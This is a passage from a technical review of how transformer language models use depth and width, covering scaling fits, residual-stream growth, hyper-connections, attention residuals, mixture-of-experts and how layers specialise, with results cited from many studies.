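$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{a}{d^{\,0.98}}+\frac{b}{\ell^{\,1.2}}+\frac{c}{D^{\,0.30}}$$

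where $d$ is the width, $\ell$ the number of blocks and $D$ the number of training tokens. The depth exponent has an uncertainty of ±0.3, so it is consistent with 1, which would mean that doubling the depth halves the part of the loss due to limited depth. At 1.2, doubling leaves 44% of it. The fit is close, with an average error of 0.4%, but the deeper models in that data were mostly wider as well, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues chose the form of the equation because it seemed plausible and did not derive it.

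Why would depth help at this rate? They consider three accounts of what the layers do.

- **Compositional assembly:** each layer builds more abstract features out of the previous layer's. Easy tokens should then need fewer layers, and deeper models should add new stages at the end.
- **Procedural assembly:** the layers follow a smooth path from input to output in short steps, and more layers make the steps finer.
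- **Ensemble averaging:** many layers make similar, slightly wrong contributions to the same result, and adding them up cancels some of the errors.

In Pythia-410m, a small open model, each middle layer turned the token's vector by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. The exceptions were mostly the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each layer turned the vector by a smaller angle, roughly proportional to 1/depth. These results fit poorly with compositional assembly, in which many tokens' vectors should stop changing early.

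The remaining two accounts predict different exponents. Under ensemble averaging, each of $\ell$ layers contributes an error of size about $1/\ell$. If the errors are independent, their sum grows with the square root of their number, so the total is about $\sqrt{\ell}\times 1/\ell=1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as $1/\ell$. For a smooth path, the error per step is about $1/\ell^2$, so the same sum gives a total of about $1/\ell^{3/2}$ and the loss falls as $1/\ell^3$. The measured exponent of 1.2 is much closer to the 1 predicted by ensemble averaging.

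Liu and colleagues tested this reasoning by training small residual networks without attention to imitate a 128-layer network. When the layers of the imitated network all had different weights, the exponent stayed near 1. When they shared the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose towards 3 during training. But if the imitated network was very confident in its outputs, training was slow and the exponent was still near 1 at the end, even for smooth paths. An exponent near 1 could therefore also mean that training was unfinished. The better evidence against a smooth path is that neighbouring layers in Pythia push the vector in nearly unrelated directions.

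### Why later blocks change the stream less

A pre-norm block rescales its input from the residual stream but adds its output back without rescaling it. All blocks therefore receive input vectors of about the same length, so early in training their outputs are also about equal in length, while the stream keeps growing as those outputs are added to it.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives how fast a step's influence on the residual stream shrinks with depth. Suppose every step adds a vector of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the rest. The squared lengths add up, so after $k$ steps the stream has length $\sqrt{k}$. The second step turns a stream of length 1 by 45 degrees. After 100 steps (50 blocks, each with an attention and a feed-forward step), the stream has length 10, and the next step turns it by less than 6 degrees. To have as much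 influence as the second step, its output would have to be ten times as long. A model can learn to do this with larger weights, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalises them.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about derivatives. The derivative of a pre-norm block is the identity plus a correction, and rescaling divides the correction by the size of the stream. As the stream grows, the block comes closer to passing its input through unchanged. The proof assumes that vectors and weights are random and independent, which isn't true after training. Even under that assumption, the proof shows only that the stream's variance grows somewhere between linearly and exponentially with depth, and the problem is severe only near the exponential end.

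Their experiments are more convincing. They trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the rescaling happened. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any single layer after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, which rescales after each addition as the original transformer did, the late layers were critical but the early ones were dispensable. Returning to post-norm is not a good fix, though, because their post-norm models failed to train at 250 million parameters and above. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found, in controlled comparisons, that deeper pre-norm models use their layers less effectively.

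Growth of the residual stream probably explains only part of the decline in the blocks' contributions. Growth alone would produce a gradual decline from the first block to the last, but in Llama 3.1 70B the contributions stay steady up to the middle and then drop sharply.

### Scaling the normalisation

The simplest repair multiplies the rescaled input of block $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. This slows the growth of the stream that later blocks have to change, although it also makes those blocks' outputs smaller. In a small model, Sun and colleagues found that it cut the variance at the last layer from about 175 to 25. A 1B model's loss fell by 0.08, and a 7B model's fell from 2.69 to 2.50. Removing the deeper layers did more damage with the repair than without it, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that those layers had become more useful.

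The 7B result is less impressive than it looks because the model was trained on 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter, where the usual optimum is around 20. Later studies have also been less favourable to scaled normalisation. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it concentrates computation in earlier layers and doesn't improve the use of later ones. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested stacks of up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate for every method. Its models with scaled normalisation got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256.

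### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four. If $X_l$ is a matrix with one stream per row, each attention or feed-forward step $F_l$ performs the update

$$X_{l+1}=A_lX_l+b_l\,F_l(c_lX_l)$$

$c_l$ determines how the step combines the streams into one input, $b_l$ determines how much of the step's output goes to each stream, and $A_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The model learns all three, and they can vary from token to token. With one stream and all three equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual connection. Mixing four streams takes little computation compared with running the step itself.

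Hyper-connections can make training unstable because they multiply many mixing matrices together. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a 27B model with hyper-connections. They found that the combined matrices could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times, and the loss suddenly jumped about 12,000 steps into training. Their solution requires the entries of $A_l$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Each mixing step then takes weighted averages, and any product of such matrices has the same properties. In practice, the largest amplification fell to about 1.6 times.

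With this constraint, the model's final loss was 0.021 lower than an ordinary model's, roughly the gap that the corrected scaling law predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 53.8% on school maths, from 22.0% to 26.0% on competition maths, and from 59.0% to 63.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training took 6.7% longer. These gains may not all come from better use of depth, because four streams also give the blocks four times as much room to store results.

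Averaging also has a drawback: information from early blocks gradually becomes the same in all the streams, even though new outputs keep adding differences. If each of two streams keeps 90% of itself and takes 10% from the other at every step, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth each time, and only about 1% is left after 20 steps. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how many independent directions survive the combined mixing. With four streams, they found 2.5 to 2.8 for unconstrained hyper-connections and only 1.4 to 1.7 for the constrained version. Stability can also remain a problem. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a large model with four constrained streams in which the output weights, which could exceed 1, still produced extreme values. Its developers gradually halved the scale of these weights during training.

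### Attention over earlier layers

Another repair gets rid of the running total. *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out the method, known as attention residuals. Instead of the sum of everything so far, step $l$ receives a weighted average of the token's embedding $v_0$ and the separate outputs $v_1,\dots,v_{l-1}$ of all earlier steps:

$$x_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{l,i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_l^{\top}\,\text{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(q_l^{\top}\,\text{Norm}(v_j)\big)}$$

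This is attention applied across depth, with one learned query $q_l$ per step. Block 60 can weight block 12's output heavily and the other outputs lightly. The weights sum to 1, so adding layers does not by itself make the input larger.

The model has to keep all those outputs in memory. A version that uses less memory adds up the outputs within each group of consecutive layers and attends only to the group totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses this version with four transformer blocks per group. A naive implementation of the full method would have tripled the activations saved during its training.

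Wang and colleagues compared ten designs at depths of 16 blocks and up, tuning the learning rate for each design. All the models have about 400 million parameters, so the deeper ones are narrower. The table shows the losses at two depths and the results of two tests on the last three quarters of the 32-block models. The first test counts the pairs of layers where skipping the earlier layer changes the later layer's output by more than 45%. The second counts the pairs where swapping the two layers changes the loss by more than 15%.

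| Design | Loss, 16 blocks | Loss, 32 blocks | Strongly dependent pairs | Pairs whose order matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Attention residuals, full | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

Extra depth made the ordinary model worse but improved the other two, which kept getting better up to 70 blocks. Scaled normalisation and the less resource-intensive variants that large models have adopted showed no consistent benefit from depth. Constrained hyper-connections did best at 24 blocks and grouped attention residuals at 20. In the 32-block grouped model, the first eight blocks gave almost no weight to one another's outputs and mostly reread the token's embedding, so grouped attention residuals still wasted a quarter of the depth.

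These are small models, and the results may not all carry over to large ones. At 1.6 billion parameters, models with full attention residuals still benefited from depth, but those with hyper-connections no longer clearly did. Even with the number of parameters held fixed, going from 16 to 70 blocks increased the computation for a 4,096-token text from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations and more than doubled the memory for stored keys and values.

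### Evidence that models do use their depth

Researchers can test whether a model needs its later layers by removing them. Csordás and colleagues describe earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU but a larger one on maths. Other studies that skipped or swapped layers also found maths to be the exception. Sun and colleagues tested their large pre-norm models on MMLU, which limits what their pruning results show. Recalling a fact may take only a few dependent steps, so a test of knowledge is a poor way to find out whether a model needs long chains of them.

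Tolerance to pruning can also mislead because other layers can apparently make up for a missing one that the model normally uses. Wang and colleagues found that models with hyper-connections coped with the loss of a single later layer about as well as ordinary models did, although the layers in the hyper-connected models depended on one another much more.

Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models tend to score higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. But at a given width, extra blocks also add parameters, so this doesn't show that the longer chain of computation improves performance.

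More direct evidence comes from tracing circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a recognisable task. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a repeated phrase. A head in one block marks each token with the token before it. A head in a later block depends on those marks to find where the current token appeared earlier, and copies what came next. Csordás and colleagues found signs of similar mechanisms in Llama 3.1 70B, sometimes linking blocks that are far apart. They also cite work that traced how a model adds numbers over several layers.

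They know of no evidence that models compose mechanisms more flexibly, sometimes using the result of a complex mechanism as the answer and at other times passing it to another complex mechanism. The swap-tracking method needs only a fixed sequence of similar steps, but open-ended reasoning in a single pass would seem to need this flexibility.

A few stages with many layers in each would fit both the circuits and the signs of averaging. Liu and colleagues give an example using the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the name of the tower, then restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time to see where this recovered the right answer. Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that retrieved information about the tower and a later one that extracted the city. The second stage depends on the first, but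 layers within a stage can share the same work, so adding layers to a stage would mainly reduce errors.

How much of its depth a model uses depends heavily on how it is trained. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used later layers, unlike in the large pretrained models. This effect was stronger when training scored only the answers and not the unpredictable wording of the questions, and accuracy on calculations longer than those in training rose from 41% to 48%. They examined only four examples by hand, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* also suggests that training affects depth use. Models that started training with few layers and gained more along the way generally used their later layers more than models trained at full depth from the start.

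Changing how a model uses its depth seems to be harder after pretraining. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic for 10,000 steps. Only the last one or two tokens before the answer were affected in later layers, and the model still processed the terms of a calculation in parallel. Developers who want a model to use more of its depth may therefore have to arrange for it before or during pretraining.

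## What additional width does, and how it trades against depth

Developers can also add parameters by making the model wider. Doubling the width d gives each token's vector twice as many numbers. It also doubles the number of hidden values in the feed-forward step, which is usually 4d. Attention heads usually stay the same size as a model grows, so a wider block has more of them. With 64 numbers per head, a block of width 1,024 has 16 heads and a block of width 2,048 has 32, which lets each token receive information from more places at once.

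The extra hidden values let a block store more. To compute one of them, the model takes the dot product of the token's vector with a learned list of d numbers. If the result is positive, the model adds a multiple of a second learned list to the residual stream. This works like a rule that adds the pattern for Paris if the vector contains the pattern for the Eiffel Tower. People describe the feed-forward steps as a store of facts because of such rules, though a real model probably spreads each fact over many of them. The model computes all the heads in a block in parallel, and likewise all the hidden values, so widening adds almost no serial steps.

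### More features than dimensions

A vector of 2,048 numbers allows at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature (a word, say, or a grammatical role) needed its own perpendicular direction, the model could not cover a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Trained models instead seem to use directions that are almost perpendicular, and there are far more of those. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present.

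Two random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/m. Careful arrangement doesn't help much once the vectors far outnumber the dimensions. If 50,000 of them share 1,024 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute dot product of about 0.031 or more. With 2,048 dimensions this minimum falls to about 0.022, so doubling the width roughly halves its square.

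Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use this geometry to explain why loss falls with width. They trained a toy network to compress n features into m numbers and then recover them:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(WW^{\top}x+b)$$

Here x lists the strengths of the n features, most of them zero. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each row of W is the direction that represents one feature. With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features. Its loss depended on how often the others occurred, so the rate of improvement with m varied with the data. With negative weight decay, which pushes the rows towards length 1, the network represented all the features in overlapping directions. The loss now came from the squared overlaps and fell in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

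Four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, roughly fit the second pattern. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as its direction. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/width, and the part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to width^−0.91, close to the toy network's exponent of −1. But the wider models in these families are mostly deeper too, so that exponent doesn't isolate the effect of width. The toy network also has no attention or stacked blocks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, accepts the measurements as evidence about the output matrix, but not as an explanation of how loss scales in the rest of the network.

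Even if the 1/width law is right, it isn't enough to determine how wide a model should be. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that widening a model at a fixed parameter count also means removing layers.

### Two shapes with a billion parameters

The blocks of a transformer with width d and depth L hold about 12d²L parameters, so halving the width and quadrupling the depth leaves the total unchanged. The table compares two such models. Their serial depth is calculated with Sheffield and colleagues' formula for a text of 2,048 tokens.

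| | 20 blocks, width 2,048 | 80 blocks, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in all blocks | 1.007 billion | 1.007 billion |
| Parameters per block | 50.3 million | 12.6 million |
| Attention heads per block | 32 | 16 |
| Hidden values per feed-forward step | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Opaque serial depth | 1,440 | 5,440 |
| Stored keys and values per token | 81,920 numbers | 163,840 numbers |

The deep model runs 80 blocks in sequence, so it gets 80 rounds of fetching and looking up instead of 20. The extra rounds could matter a lot on a task like tracking swaps, if the model learns to use them. The wide model has twice as much room for features in each token's vector and, by the 1/m rule, half the interference between them.

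Neither width nor depth has a clear advantage in storing facts. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mixture of Parrots* that an ordinary transformer needs roughly n parameters to memorise n arbitrary yes-or-no labels, whatever its width and depth. This is because there are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples, and the model needs a different setting of its weights for each.

The deep model is slower because its blocks must run one after another and smaller matrices use a processor less efficiently. It also does more arithmetic, because the computation needed to compare tokens grows with depth times width. Kaplan and colleagues' operation counts imply that it needs about 8% more computation per token on a text of 2,048 tokens and 57% more on one of 32,768. Running time can increase by more than the computation does. When Wang and colleagues timed their 400-million-parameter models, the GPU-hours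 rose sharply towards the deepest shapes. Narrow blocks can help on a device with little memory, which can load them one at a time.

Deep models are also harder to train. An 80-block model adds four times as many outputs to the residual stream as a 20-block model, so a learning rate that suits the shallow model may not suit the deep one. Wide models can also fail. Wang and colleagues trained 500-million-parameter models with hyper-connections, and the gradients exploded in the widest and shallowest one.

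### Early evidence on shape

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a model's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. By their scaling law, though, a model needs almost 50% more parameters to reduce its loss by 3%.

Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* that depth helps only if the model is wide enough. Their theory splits the input tokens into two groups and counts the products needed to write the model's output as a sum, where each product multiplies a function of one group by a function of the other. A larger number means the model can represent more complicated dependence between the groups. This number grows doubly exponentially with depth up to a depth proportional to the logarithm of the width, after which adding layers helps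 no more than widening. The width needed to benefit from further layers therefore grows exponentially with depth.

The theory leaves out softmax, normalisation and the feed-forward nonlinearity, so its relevance to real transformers depends on the experiments. In networks of 6 to 48 layers, Levine and colleagues did find that deeper models overtook shallower ones only above a certain size, and that this size grew about exponentially with depth. Their fit gives an optimal depth of 38 layers for 760 million parameters and 42 for 1.3 billion, so one of the models in the table has too many layers and the other too few. The fit also suggests that GPT-3 should have had 80 layers instead of 96, and that a trillion-parameter model needs only 95, with a width of about 30,000.

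Depth may have effects that loss does not measure. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) tested whether deeper models are better at combining familiar parts in new ways. One task was to translate sentences into logical formulas. In some test sentences, a noun that had been only a subject in the task's training examples appeared as an object. Deeper models did better, even when compared with shallower models that had equal loss on ordinary text. But on this task the benefit levelled off after four to six layers. Nearly all of the benefit was on sentences that used familiar words in new roles, and even the deepest models failed systematically on new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting.

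These models had a smaller feed-forward step to offset their extra layers. Their residual stream stayed at full width, so the results don't show what happens when features have less room in it. The models were also small, with at most 374 million parameters.

### Carrying training settings across depths

Developers usually tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. If the best rate changes with depth, comparing models of different depths and widths at a single rate may measure how well that rate suits each model instead of the effect of its shape.

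Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, compared shapes close to those in the table. A model with 24 layers and a width of 1,792 reached a lower loss (2.821) than one with 80 layers and a width of 1,024 (2.978). They conclude that current models are several times too deep. But they used the same learning rate for every shape and trained each model only once. Their rule of thumb also fits their results poorly. It allows about 19 layers at a width of 2,432, but their best 3-billion-parameter model had 40 layers at that width.

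Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, give rules for adjusting the settings, which they call CompleteP. The central one scales down what each attention or feed-forward step adds to the residual stream. If $L_0$ is the depth of the model used for tuning and $L$ the depth of the new one, the update becomes

$$h_{l+1}=h_l+\frac{L_0}{L}\,F_l(h_l)$$

When the depth increases from 20 blocks to 80, each block's output is multiplied by a quarter. The learning rate of the main weight matrices is inversely proportional to width and does not depend on depth.

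Earlier work recommended dividing by the square root of the depth instead. That also keeps the stream at a reasonable size, but Dey and colleagues show that, in a simplified network, it makes each block learn more like a linear model as the network deepens. When training changes a block's weights, its output changes by a part proportional to the weight changes plus a nonlinear remainder. Under the square-root rule, the remainder shrinks relative to the proportional part as depth grows, whereas Dey and colleagues' rule keeps the two in proportion.

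With CompleteP, the best learning rate stayed about the same from 2 layers to 128, and the penalty for extreme depth fell by about half. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters in their blocks, going from 32 layers to 179 raised the loss from 2.286 to 2.330 with CompleteP, and from 2.302 to 2.386 with rules that adjusted only for width. At this size, CompleteP kept the loss within 1% of the optimum down to a width-to-depth ratio of about 12. The 80-block model in the table has a ratio of 12.8, so its depth would probably raise the loss only slightly with CompleteP.

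The method has since spread to other optimisers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found that similar rules let a learning rate tuned at one width and depth carry over approximately to others when training with Muon, a newer alternative to the usual optimiser.

### Is there a best ratio?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive a best ratio from a loss with one term that falls as 1/width and another that falls as 1/depth. If the terms are a/d and b/L, then for a fixed number of parameters the sum is smallest at

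$$\frac{d}{L}=\frac{a}{2b}$$

Fitting this to the Chinchilla data gives an optimal ratio of about 64. The 20-block model in the table has a ratio of 102, and the part of its loss that depends on shape is about 3% above the minimum. For the 80-block model, that part is about 25% above the minimum. Most of the total loss comes from the unpredictability of text, so shape changes the total by a much smaller percentage. Liu and Gore find that any ratio from about 20 to 180 does nearly as well as the optimum.

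Their formula implies that the best ratio stays constant as models grow, but experiments suggest that it rises. Dey and colleagues found this between 50 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) found it in models trained on particle-physics data, where the best ratio grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count. At exactly that rate, the best depth would stay constant while width grew. If language models followed the same rule, larger ones would gain no serial steps in a forward pass, but this is a long extrapolation because the particle-physics models had at most about 100 million parameters.

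The best ratio of width to depth also depends on how the blocks connect. In the depth benchmark of Wang and colleagues, most conventional designs did best at ratios between 43 and 76, while hyper-connections and full attention residuals kept improving as the ratio fell to 9. The gains from depth persisted when the benchmark held the blocks' parameters fixed, so they can't be fully explained by narrow models having smaller vocabulary tables, which leave more of a fixed total parameter budget for the blocks. The gains were especially clear on science and maths problems.

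### Mixture-of-experts as sparse widening

A wider feed-forward step stores more, but every token has to pay for all of it. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by replacing the feed-forward step with many smaller ones, called experts, and running only a few for each token. The router, a small learned matrix, holds one vector $r_j$ for each expert. It scores expert $j$ by the dot product $r_j\cdot x$ with the token's vector $x$ and selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The output is a weighted sum of their results:

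$$y=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_j\,E_j(x)$$

$E_j$ is expert $j$, and the weight $g_j$ depends on the expert's score. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count, the number of parameters that one token uses, largely determines the computation.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a current open model with 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active. Its width is 2,688, and it has 23 expert layers alongside attention and recurrent layers. In each expert layer, a router picks six of 128 experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. The 128 experts have 1,856 hidden values each, and the shared expert has 3,712. Each expert layer therefore has 241,280 hidden values, about 90 times the model's width, but a token uses only 14,848 of them. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model of this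 kind, was much less sparse, with about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters active, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

The experts in a layer run in parallel, so adding experts adds no rounds of computation. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares two models that each have 15 layers and 998 million active parameters. Experts raise one model's total to 8.5 billion parameters, but each token still passes through 15 layers.

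Adding experts also doesn't widen the residual stream or the attention heads, which can limit how much the experts help. Jelassi and colleagues prove this limit for a one-layer model that has to decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected through a third. Attention must first compress the relevant links into a single vector, which is the experts' only input. If that vector is too narrow, it loses information that no number of experts can recover. The proof doesn't cover deeper models, which could gather the links over several layers.

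Memorisation is different, because the router can divide the examples among the experts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, memorising a billion random examples takes about a billion active parameters in an ordinary model, but only about a million in a one-layer expert model of width 1,000.

Jelassi and colleagues found a similar split in the language models they trained. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched ordinary models with the same total number of parameters on tests of world knowledge, but did worse on maths and common-sense reasoning. This comparison favours the ordinary models, which used far more computation per token. The paper cites earlier studies in which mixture-of-experts models always did better when both designs had the same compute. The models were also small, dating from 2024 and trained on 65 billion tokens, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

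Mixture-of-experts models save computation, but the whole model has to stay in memory even though each token uses only a fraction of it. The router also has to spread tokens evenly enough that no expert becomes a bottleneck. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* finds that these models overfit more than ordinary ones when training repeats the same data, which could become a bigger problem as developers run short of new text.

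## How identical blocks come to do different jobs

The experts in a mixture-of-experts layer all have the same design, and nobody assigns them jobs. Any difference in what they do comes from training. The same is true of the blocks in an ordinary transformer. People who worry about repeating one block often assume that blocks with the same design will all do the same thing.

### How training separates blocks that start alike

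The layers of a trained transformer differ only in their position and weight values, as Sun, Pickett and colleagues point out in *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024). The layers already differ in both ways before training begins.

A "neuron" is a hidden value in a feed-forward step, together with its two learned lists of weights. If two neurons in a block started with the same weights, they would respond identically to every token and training would adjust them identically, so they would never become different. Random initial weights prevent this by making each neuron slightly more useful for some things than for others, and training builds on those differences.

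Blocks would drift apart even if they all started with the same weights, because they sit in different places. Training adjusts the weights $W_l$ of block $l$ according to the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial W_l}=\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial h_{l+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial W_l}$$

The first factor depends on the blocks above, which turn the block's output into a prediction. The second depends on the blocks below, which supply the block's input.

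Suppose two toy blocks each turn a number h into h + wh², with w = 0.5 in both. An input of 2 becomes 4 after the first block and 12 after the second. A tiny increase in the first block's w raises the final output by 20 times that increase, while the same change in the second block raises it by 16 times. The first training step therefore gives the two blocks different weights. In a looped model, both passes use a single shared weight, so training adds the two effects and makes one change to that weight.

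Small differences between blocks can then grow. Once an early block has learned the first half of an induction head, a later block can lower the loss by learning the second half, while learning the first half again would lower it little.

Most of this sorting seems to happen in pretraining. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by how much they contribute on text from various domains, then compared the rankings at successive checkpoints. The median correlation between neighbouring rankings was 0.84 to 0.94 during pretraining and above 0.99 in the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Those stages usually involve much less training, which may explain part of the difference.

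### What blocks do at different depths

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark propose in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) that language models work in four stages. The first blocks join tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of a word or a first and last name. The next blocks build up features of the text without making much progress towards a prediction. From about the middle of the stack, many neurons jointly turn those features into candidates for the next token. The last blocks sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer useful.

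Several measurements fit this account. Attention heads in early blocks attend mostly to nearby tokens, and one in Pythia 2.8B carries information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85% of the way through. In the final blocks, they are outnumbered by neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens. But Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages fuzzy and note that any one token may follow a different course. The largest model they studied had 6.9 billion parameters.

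*LLM Neuroanatomy II*, a 2026 blog post by David Noel Ng, reports a similar pattern in a newer and larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. Ng gave the model a factual sentence and a poetic one, each in English and Chinese. From about layer 10 to layer 50 of its 64 layers, sentences with the same meaning in different languages had more similar vectors than sentences with different meanings in the same language. Near both ends of the stack, language mattered more. Four sentences are very little evidence, but the result is what we would expect from the stages.

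The stages probably depend on the data as well as on the design. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) finds groups of similar layers in transformers that make predictions from tables, but argues that the stages are spread over the layers differently than in language models.

### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

If blocks have different jobs, rearranging them should do damage. When Lad and colleagues deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, the models generally kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, although interfering with the first layer ruined the output. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

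Sun, Pickett and colleagues made more drastic changes to the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They skipped a range of middle layers, reversed or shuffled them, or ran them in parallel on the same input and averaged the results. Performance declined gradually in each case, and shuffling did less damage than reversing, which did less than skipping. Scores on maths and reasoning tests fell fastest. The middle layers can evidently use one another's output even in the wrong order, so they must represent information in much the same way.

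By far the most damaging change was to keep the number of layers but give all the middle ones the weights of the centre layer. Scores soon fell to the level of guessing, well below what the model managed with those layers removed. The change would have been harmless if the middle layers all did the same thing. So the middle layers share a format for their results but do different work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a transformer does one thing over and over.

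Running some layers twice, while keeping all the others, can improve a model's accuracy. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, tried repeating or skipping every run of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy collapsed when the run crossed layer 6. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and skipping layers after about layer 25 made little difference. The best layers to repeat vary between models. *CircuitProbe* (2026) gives layers 7–9 for Qwen2.5-32B and layers 12–14 for Devstral-24B, and reports no known pattern that would predict them from a model's depth, width or training data.

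The gains from repeating layers are easy to overestimate. Ng tested Qwen3.5-27B on 16 maths questions and 16 questions about emotions, scoring each set out of 1. Repeating 11 middle layers raised the two scores by a combined 0.21. When he retested 397 promising arrangements on about 120 maths questions and 140 emotion questions, the best gained only 0.13. Repeating layer 33 alone gained 0.11, nearly all of it on the emotion questions. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports consistent but modest gains.

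*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) proposed a small network that chooses which layers a model should skip or repeat for each question to improve its answers, and Westerhoff and colleagues retested the idea on six models. When they ran 100 fixed arrangements of the layers on each maths question, at least one gave the right answer on 72% of questions, against 28% for the normal order. But that compares 100 attempts with one. With five attempts each, the best five arrangements solved 43% of questions and five random samples from the unchanged model solved 37%.

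In the main experiments, the choosing network's first choice was always the normal layer order. Rearranging the layers corrected wrong answers about 1.5 times as often when the original answer was already close to the right one. Rearrangement therefore seems to help mostly when the model has nearly reached the right answer.

In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) reports much larger differences between layers. He replaced each layer of a 30-layer model with the average of its two neighbours and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Replacing layer 11 raised perplexity by 63,419%, while replacing layer 17 lowered it by 0.6%.

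This is weak evidence, because it comes from one model with 135 million parameters and a test set of ten sentences. The method is also questionable. The seventh neuron of one layer has no particular relation to the seventh neuron of another, so averaging the two layers' weights produces a scrambled layer, and the score partly reflects the harm from that scrambling. The final layer counts as redundant by this method, with a change of 0%, yet adding noise to its weights raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289.

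Even with a better test, a ranking of single layers can be misleading. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 separately raised the loss by amounts totaling 0.025, but removing all three together raised it by only 0.008. The separate effects did add up for layers spaced further apart.

### Neurons for language, maths, objects and people

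*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of specialisation by subject. The study tested six models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. None has expert modules or any other built-in division of labour.

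Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ in one detail, which changes the answer. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". To find the neurons responsible, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which gives neuron $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i=\big(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

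Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ measures how strongly the model favors the original question's answer over the alternative question's. A neuron that responds to plurals has a large first factor. The second factor is large only if changing the neuron's activation would affect the choice of verb. Their product estimates how much $m$ would change if the neuron had the activation it has on the alternative question. Each model has 1.3 to 2.5 million of these neurons, so testing them one by one would be far too slow.

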